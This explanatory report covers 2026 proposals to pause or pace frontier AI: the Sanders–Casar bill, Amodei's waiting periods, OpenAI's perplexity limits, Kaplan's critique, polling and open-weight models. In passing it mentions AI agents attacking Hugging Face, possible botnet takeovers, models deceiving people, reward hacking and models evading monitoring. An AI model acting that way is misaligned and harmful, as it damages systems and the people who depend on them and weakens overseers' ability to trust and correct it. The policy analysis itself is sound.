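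Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests how a company could reduce the risk of pausing first. It would stop capabilities research, move those staff to safety work and products, and resume training if others did not follow. This would limit its loss to a few months of progress. The company could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone. But Irving acknowledges that the plan requires acting on ambiguous evidence, which companies are not used to doing. For example, executives would have to decide whether a rival's partial pause counts as following.

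A pause could also end in a sudden jump in the effective computation used to train models. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, training computation and efficiency each triple. If a two-year pause stopped only large training runs, and chips and better methods kept accumulating at that rate, a company could train a model with about 81 times as much effective computation (9 × 9) on the day the pause ended as before it began. If the pause also stopped research on efficiency, the jump would be about ninefold. It would nearly disappear if the stock of chips stopped growing as well.

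Even an 81-fold jump would only bring developers to where they would have been without a pause. But everyone would lose the intermediate models, whose smaller failures serve as warnings. People learned a great deal from the Hugging Face attack because the agents were too weak to do much damage. Governments could restore some of those intermediate steps by raising the training limit gradually, perhaps threefold at a time. They would then have to keep enforcing a limit after the pause officially ended, against companies whose expensive chips were sitting idle.

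### Checking compliance and restraining the enforcer

Koonin objects that such rules are hard to verify. Supporters answer that governments can monitor the hardware. Frontier training needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. Ideas are much harder to track, since a researcher can develop a more efficient method with a small experiment and carry it home on a laptop.

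Better methods would also weaken the limits on hardware. If efficiency tripled each year, after three years 10^24 operations would achieve what had previously taken 27 times as many, and the treaty would need a lower threshold and inspections of smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues accept that such advances could make their agreement less effective, which is why it restricts research as well as training. Their treaty would probably catch a government building a giant data centre in secret, but would be less likely to catch a small group gradually improving its methods.

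An authority that could enforce all this would be very powerful, because its inspectors would need access to every large data centre and whoever decided when training could resume would have enormous influence over the companies. The government might also exempt its own military laboratories. Inspections by rival countries would help prevent this, because American and Chinese inspectors would each have a reason to expose the other side's cheating. These inspections would do less to protect a company or a citizen from their own government.

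Olson reports that David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley worry that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve those labs' lead. Whether it would depends on how the pause works. Under a fixed limit on training, the leader would have to stop first, while a company two years behind could continue until it reached the same limit, so the lead would shrink. A ban on all new training, or a licence that only today's leaders could obtain, would preserve the lead.

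Continuing the race can concentrate power too. The essayist Scott Alexander has defended a fallback in which the most safety-minded companies build powerful AI as early as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is in practice the nationalist argument for racing, since in both cases a group decides it is the good side and must get there first. He is right that the winner's good intentions would not give anyone else control over it. A treaty would at least involve more than one government, though most of the world would still depend on the countries that led it.

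### Undesirable or unattainable

Some of these objections would apply even if everyone complied with a pause, while others are only that not everyone would comply. Someone who thinks a pause would be bad even with full compliance should oppose it even if China signed a verifiable treaty, and should prefer rules that let development continue. Someone who objects only because they doubt compliance has a reason to work on what is still needed to secure it, such as a register of chips, trained inspectors and talks between governments, and to support weaker rules in the meantime.

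President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If winning is the goal, the leading country loses by stopping even if its rivals stop too.

Alexander holds the second view. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. His essay *Against SURA* opposes the campaign to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which asks individual companies and employees to stop without waiting for others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees sharply but thinks the practical differences are smaller than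 they first appear. Both want a global pause but differ over what to do while there isn't one.

Whether a pause is attainable also depends partly on whether people believe it is. PauseAI, a campaign group active in more than 15 countries, reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with it but said she could not act without public support. Voters who assume politicians will never agree to a pause have little reason to ask for one, so politicians may not hear from them.

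### How Americans answer different questions

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares the wording and results of five American polls from 2026 on how fast AI is moving.

| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow the development of powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
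| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough, or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |
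| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6% |

Only Quinnipiac and CBS offered stopping as an answer, and their results differ widely although they interviewed people about a week apart. Quinnipiac asked about stopping powerful systems until a condition was met, while CBS asked about stopping research and development in general, with no end point. The pollsters also used different samples, so wording may not explain the whole gap. In both polls, slowing down was more popular than stopping, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

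Democrats are more worried than Republicans. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. The gap was smaller when AP-NORC asked about the pace of development, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying it was too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) also reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, which could matter if a pause gave the government much more power.

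Campaigners at Team Human cite a higher figure, saying that 68% of voters back a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) presented the same percentage as support for a specific bill, but the sponsors did not unveil that bill until two weeks later, so voters could react only to a description of it. The combined figure also doesn't show how many voters would support a long pause without the ban. None of these results establishes support for a decades-long treaty.

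### The pause bill in Congress

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

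People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, call the "corporate death penalty". In his announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders argues that companies had already promised to stop if they could no longer operate safely. He quotes past commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and accuses all three of failing to act on them.

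The bill's broad definition of superintelligence covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a wide range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human abilities. The permanent ban could therefore apply to a product already on sale. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people, which some models already do. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but its scope would depend largely on how the new department applied these definitions.

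The pause would also begin without a treaty, although the bill tells the government to seek one. That leaves it open to the objection about rivals, which Casar acknowledged some people had raised. Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill. But the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban and asked for a "more measured approach".

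Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had earlier proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres to give Congress time to write national safeguards (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). The moratorium would slow the growth of computing power but let companies keep training models in the data centres they already have.

Neither bill had become law by early December, and the superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass from the start. On the day that bill was released, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, asked for something narrower. He wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", and a verifiable pause would also need those inspections.

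## Waiting periods and capability limits that slow development without stopping it

Pacing, unlike a general pause, would let developers keep training stronger models, but it would give people time to examine each new one before it speeds up work on the next. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed requiring this by law, while OpenAI proposed limits that developers would agree on among themselves.

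### Amodei's two plans

Two developments convinced Amodei that AI companies had to slow down. The first, he writes in his September essay, was that progress had accelerated drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

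He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, so that outsiders can check any promise to slow down.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The United States keeps its export controls in the meantime.

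Anthropic took the first step alone. The second was the vaguest, because it did not settle what exactly companies should limit.

The November essay gives a fuller answer, in the form of an outline for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises its five elements:

1. **Risk assessments:** companies assess a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, not only when they release it, and disclose serious incidents.
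2. **Testing and auditing:** the government or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block a release or an internal training run.
3. **Embedded evaluators:** the law makes them compulsory.
4. **A speed limit:** a company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Capability thresholds:** the government blocks training or deployment when a model's safety and security have not kept up with its abilities.

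In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). He also wants the federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

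### How the waiting period would work

Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to help develop its successor. Companies can currently do this as soon as training ends. Under a 90-day rule, a company that finished training a model on 1 March could not have it write training code, run experiments or produce practice problems for the next model until 30 May. In the meantime, older models could continue that work and staff could study the new one.

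The length of a waiting period matters because careful checks take time. METR had two weeks to query Mythos 5.1, and its investigation of the Hugging Face attack came out more than six weeks after the attack began. Two weeks is therefore enough for a quick look at a model, while 60 to 90 days might give evaluators time to find a problem and the company time to fix it.

Someone has to decide which work the rule forbids. If a new model finds a security flaw in the training software, and the repair also makes training faster, the repair could count as either security work or capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, address this question in a proposal to limit computing power. They want a definition that still slows progress when companies relabel their work, and that reasonable experts would apply the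 same way. Classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet both requirements, but it would leave no exemption for safety research. They therefore propose a narrower definition that errs on the side of counting too much work as capabilities work.

The rule would also have to cover other companies. If a developer sold its new model during the wait, a rival could use it for capabilities research before the developer was allowed to. This is a realistic problem. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, most people at Google DeepMind may have been using Anthropic's models.

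### Anthropic's own delays

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it. Amodei said the delay could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

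The company also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. It wants to use the delay of at least six weeks to better protect model weights and improve alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers.

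These steps put Anthropic at a disadvantage, since by Amodei's account the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them if a rival pulls ahead. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, although one morning's trading can't show whether investors thought the delays would do little harm or had feared something worse.

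### How much a wait slows progress

Suppose a company takes 60 days to build each generation of models and can do nothing until the newest model is available to help. Without a wait, it produces about six generations a year. A wait of w days stretches each cycle to 60 + w days, which cuts the number of generations per year by

w / (60 + w)

A 14-day wait therefore cuts it by about 19% (14 ÷ 74), and a 90-day wait by 60% (90 ÷ 150).

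In practice, older models and human researchers would continue the work during the wait. If they work at a fraction v of the speed that the new model would allow, a wait of w days delays the work by only (1 − v)w days. At half speed, for example, a 14-day wait delays it by seven days.

| Wait | Generations per year if work stops | Reduction | Generations per year if work continues at half speed | Reduction |
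|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | – | 6.1 | – |
| 14 days | 4.9 | 19% | 5.4 | 10% |
| 60 days | 3.0 | 50% | 4.1 | 33% |
| 90 days | 2.4 | 60% | 3.5 | 43% |

Even half speed may exaggerate the effect. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and some progress comes from bigger training runs and more data. If the overall figure is 1.2, a company that lost all help from AI would still work at 83% of its former speed (1 ÷ 1.2). A 14-day wait would set it back a little over two days per generation, slowing its progress by less than 4%. With older models still available, it would lose even less time.

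That estimate is months old, and AI's share of the work has grown since. Suppose AI eventually shortened the cycle to ten days, and progress depended entirely on the newest model. A company could then produce more than 36 generations a year without a wait, 15 with a 14-day wait, and fewer than 4 with a 90-day wait. The 90-day wait would slow development only a little while people and older models still did much of the work, but sharply if AI began rapidly improving itself. That is a good property in a safety rule, and it makes "speed limit" a fair name for the 90-day wait, though 14 days is too short to limit development much even in this extreme case.

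### OpenAI's rising limits

Hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposed limits, which could rise as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

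To measure capability, they suggest perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model reads a text and estimates what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it gives probability p₁ to the first token that actually appears, p₂ to the second, and so on for N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. At 50%, the perplexity is 2 and the log-perplexity is about 0.69. Lower values are better for both measures. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss" when they measure it after the first stage of training.

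To predict the next line of a proof or a program well, a model has to learn some mathematics or programming. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other techniques harness intelligence that comes from training models to predict. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own scores even though competitors can see from them where it stands.

His version of the proposal is more specific than Altman and Brockman's. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He wants developers not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

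Developers may not have long to agree. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's scores for 13 models on code the company had kept out of their training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the old rate, a model family would take about 11 months to cross Pachocki's window, which is 0.02 wide. At the new rate, it would take about seven weeks. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden change is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test data is small.

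Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". That is a fair description of its present effect, because developers cannot be held to a limit that has no number. But OpenAI has given other developers a measure and some data to negotiate over, which the White House accord did not do.

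### Why one number is not enough

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, values pretraining loss as a research tool but sees three problems with basing a limit on it (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

The biggest problem is that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models shows how much the measure can miss as a result. The index in the last column measures the finished models' capabilities (higher is better).

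| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at prediction, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite being better at prediction. Kaplan found the same pattern in three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

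A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to work more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Rewarding a model for results can teach it to raise its score instead of doing the task. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that companies could spend the time finding better training methods to use when the limit rises.

Companies could also manipulate the perplexity measurement. They usually want perplexity to be low, but under a limit they would want a capable model to look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example, in which a model never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. An auditor would spot that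 immediately, but detecting subtler tricks would require someone to read the training code and data.

Honest companies can also get numbers that are hard to compare. Suppose two models give the same sentence the same total probability, with a negative logarithm of 12. If one company's software splits the sentence into 12 tokens and the other's splits it into 16, the log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.75, and the second model looks far more advanced. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic does use more tokens per word than OpenAI. Measuring per character instead of per token would remove this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Kaplan says each company currently measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves.

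Training compute, the measure in most existing laws, is no better. Kaplan writes that improved methods have contributed more than additional compute to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, California's threshold, and some of those models advanced the frontier. He adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders can't apply this measure reliably. Compute still matters a great deal for research because companies need it to test new methods, so it is more useful for slowing a whole company's research than for judging one model's capabilities.

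Kaplan proposes combining measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power.

Combining more measures will not produce a scale with equal units, however. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI capability has them. A rise from 130 to 140 on an index may be a much smaller step than a rise from 140 to 150. If regulators raised a limit by ten points each year, they could allow a modest improvement one year and a dangerous one the next. A threshold tied to a specific ability, such as disabling a monitoring system, would be easier to interpret than a point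 on a general scale.

Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because developers could correct a flawed standard once it was in place. Their main reservation is that companies would store up better training methods while the limit held, so a sudden jump in capabilities could follow, as it could after a pause. Thieves could also steal those methods. Larsen and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on them as well. A waiting period creates a smaller version of the same problem, since a finished model is ready for use on the day the wait ends.

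### Why rivals may need legal cover

Anthropic can delay its own models without asking anyone, but an agreement with OpenAI and Google that all three will delay theirs is legally riskier. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who jointly hold back better products can look like a cartel.

A safety motive may not shield developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the society and rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument. An agreement only on how to test models would be easier to defend, because courts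 often accept technical standards that benefit customers.

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Justice Department could say in advance that it does not intend to sue, but that would not stop customers from suing for three times their losses. Congress could give full protection by passing an antitrust exemption, but David Sacks opposes one.

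Amodei's waiting period would avoid the antitrust problem if Congress wrote it into law, because each company would then be obeying a statute instead of an agreement with its rivals. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for such a law. OpenAI's proposal carries more antitrust risk, since it depends on developers accepting common limits. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that companies could adopt individually, which would reduce the risk, but a court might still find an agreement if the companies had settled on the numbers together beforehand.

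### Too weak, or a pause under another name

Häggström thinks slowing down is no substitute for stopping, and the calculation supports him on Anthropic's 14-day delay. Karpf argued that the proposals in the September plan all benefited Anthropic, which was leading the race, and that the company could revise them when they got in its way. Anthropic describes its delays as experiments, which gives his second point some force. But both criticisms are weaker against a compulsory 90-day wait, which Anthropic could not revise and which would slow development most when AI was doing most of the research.

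People who fear a disguised pause have more reason to worry about other parts of the two proposals than about a fixed wait, which ends on a known date. Amodei's capability thresholds have no end date, and Parekh writes that, together with compulsory testing, they come close to "a license to train". METR found in October that Anthropic's risk report could not confidently rule out misalignment. If an agency required that degree of confidence before it allowed a stronger model, Anthropic might have to stop training, and so might everyone else. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but a strict reading of the evidence could lead to one under his outline.

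Pachocki's limit could have the same result. If nobody found a successor to today's monitoring tools, companies that kept the agreement could never train a better predictor, though they could keep improving existing models through reinforcement learning. Supporters of a pause might welcome that. A company deciding whether to sign would want to know who judges when developers have reached the milestone.

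Whether pacing favours the leader depends on the rule. A wait that applied only to models that advance the frontier would burden the leader most, because a rival 90 days behind could catch up while the leader waited. A common limit on capability would also let others close the gap, because the leader would reach it first. Thresholds that depend on safeguards are more likely to protect the leader. Anthropic can move more than 100 technical staff to safety work, while a smaller developer with an equally capable model may not have that many. A law could reduce this advantage by requiring companies to publish the safety methods that earned approval, so that smaller developers could use them.

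## Which developers a national rule would miss

If Congress wrote Amodei's waiting period into law, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to obey it, but Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, and anyone who had downloaded those models would not. How much this matters depends largely on how close such models are to the frontier.

### How far behind the followers are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best model the public could use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by finding when a proprietary model had first matched each open-weight model's score on an index designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Anthropic's newest public model had reached 368 by then. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's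 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. In the spring, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. It also found that Chinese models, open or not, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

The gap in hacking ability has narrowed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the frontier by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But a model with a good general score can still be weaker at hacking. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32% on a government cyber test in July, while top American models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

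All these figures leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the leaders are probably further ahead than they appear in the public comparison.

### Foreign developers

A voluntary accord covers only the companies that sign it, and all six signatories of the White House accord are American. A national law can reach a foreign developer that wants customers in the country. Under the EU's AI Act, a Chinese company that offers a model in Europe has the same duties as an American one and can lose access to the market if it fails to meet them.

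Market access gives a government much less leverage over a model that people download for free. On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported the results of a joint investigation. They found that companies from start-ups to Fortune 500 firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems. They also found that much of this use was hard to track, and that the United States had no open-weight alternative competitive on both price and performance.

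The committees examined three companies: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's blog summary of the report, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb's customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen model include an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, and the blog found no accusation that any of the three companies had broken a law. Three companies are too few to show how common the use of Chinese models is, but an American threat to shut a Chinese developer out of the market may not cost it any sales, because companies like Airbnb and DoorDash can use Chinese models without paying the developer.

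The law would have to bind the American user or the companies that serve that user. Airbnb runs its Qwen models through providers in the United States, so Congress could forbid cloud providers to host a model that had failed a government test. Cloud providers could also report foreign customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model, as the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. The government could also use procurement rules. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban would affect many companies that sell to the government, but not a criminal running a model on a private computer.

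Chip controls act on the developer itself. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, tightening and loosening the limits several times. With fewer chips, a developer can run fewer experiments, do smaller training runs and serve fewer customers. But the controls don't make anyone test a model for danger, and a developer can partly make up for having fewer chips with better methods. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 on the same index. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the difference in computation would still be wide even if the estimate were far off.

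Smuggling weakens the controls further. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips, PBS News reported. Chips could still be useful in a negotiation if, for example, Washington licensed sales only to developers that admit inspectors. Amodei wants to keep the controls, while Huang has argued the other side on China all year, as Parekh notes.

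### Open-weight models

Users can remove the voluntary safeguards on an open-weight model. For Z.ai's newest model, this costs a few thousand dollars in computing power, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The Decoder points out that users can also share copies and run them on private systems beyond anyone's control.

Z.ai did show some restraint. In August it judged its model GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It ran safety tests with selected security partners during the delay, then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models best at hacking. The delay gave defenders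 some warning, but Z.ai cannot require registration for copies people already have.

A national law can apply to an open-weight model before release if the developer is based in the country. Congress could require Amazon to have a model like Ergo tested first, including with its safeguards removed. After release, officials could order websites to take down a dangerous model, but this would stop only casual users, not people who already had a copy or could find one abroad.

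Strict rules here would harm legitimate users. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who use a small model on their phones to diagnose cassava disease without an internet connection. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer and declined it. Congress was instead advancing a bill to promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If American models were good enough, companies might switch to them without a ban, and the developers of those models would be subject to American law. But attackers would still choose whichever model suited them best.

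### Small and specialised models

Small developers rarely sign pledges, and most frontier laws deliberately exempt them. David Sacks is right that the rules Amodei wants are a poor fit for most small custom models. Airbnb, for example, has a model that summarises about 250,000 customer support cases, and assessing its potential for catastrophe would waste money. VandeHei and Allen report that safety advocates say small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove most of their guardrails.

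A law could place most of the duty on whoever releases the original model, and cover companies that customise it only when their changes add a dangerous ability. That condition would have to depend on what the model can do, because a threshold based on training computation can miss even a strong general model. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took a little over half the computation that brings a model under the EU's stricter duties.

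Specialised models need separate treatment. A model trained on DNA sequences can be tiny compared with a chatbot and still help someone design a dangerous virus. President Biden's 2023 order therefore set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its threshold for other models. That threshold ended when President Trump revoked the order. Lawmakers can also intervene later, by requiring companies that make custom DNA to check what their customers order. This would work regardless of which model designed the sequence or where its developer was.

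### Models used only inside the company

The country where a developer works has clear legal authority over its unreleased models, but officials may not know what those models can do. Under voluntary frameworks, the company decides what to reveal. California's law requires summaries of the risks from internal use but gives the state no power to stop that use.

A government can't use market access to regulate a model that nobody sells. Cloud providers could report unusually large training runs by their customers, but Google trains models in its own data centres and would be reporting on itself. A government that buys other products from a developer could require access to internal models in the contract, but the developer could refuse it. Direct legal duties are more dependable. Amodei's outline covers internal models from the start of training, partly because, as Parekh explains, thieves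 can steal an internal model as easily as a released one. A theft could also give a foreign rival the leader's newest model and eliminate the gap that Raschka measured.

An American law cannot put inspectors inside a Chinese laboratory. For models that foreign developers keep internal, the United States has chip controls and intelligence work, and otherwise depends on agreements between governments.

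### Whether rules at home hand the lead to China

Trump objects to global controls on the grounds that the country that wins the AI race wins everything. A domestic rule would make the United States lose that race only if it slowed American developers substantially, their lead was short, and Chinese developers kept going at full speed.

The cost of compliance varies enormously between rules. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time and delays almost nothing. A 45-day government test before release would cut a 93-day public lead to 48 days, but only once, because the company could keep developing its next model during the test. A waiting period applies to every generation, so its effect accumulates. If it cuts the leader's speed by a share r while a rival L days behind continues as before, the rival draws level after

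L / r

days. The table applies this to the waits discussed earlier, assuming that older models and human researchers keep working at half speed during each wait.

| Wait for each generation | Cut in speed | How long a 93-day lead lasts | How long a seven-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | About 2½ years | Nearly 6 years |
| 60 days | 33% | About 9 months | 21 months |
| 90 days | 43% | About 7 months | 16 months |

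The argument is therefore weak against disclosure and testing, but it is a serious objection to a long wait that binds only American companies. It is strongest when AI greatly speeds up development, which is the situation the wait is meant to address. If AI shortened the development cycle to ten days, adding a 90-day wait to each cycle would cut the leader's speed by 90%, and a 93-day lead would last little more than three months.

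The formula treats the rival's speed as independent of the leader's, which is probably wrong. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect American models' answers and copy their abilities. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on this copying, it would slow when American developers slowed. Better checks on who is using American models would lengthen the American lead without slowing American developers.

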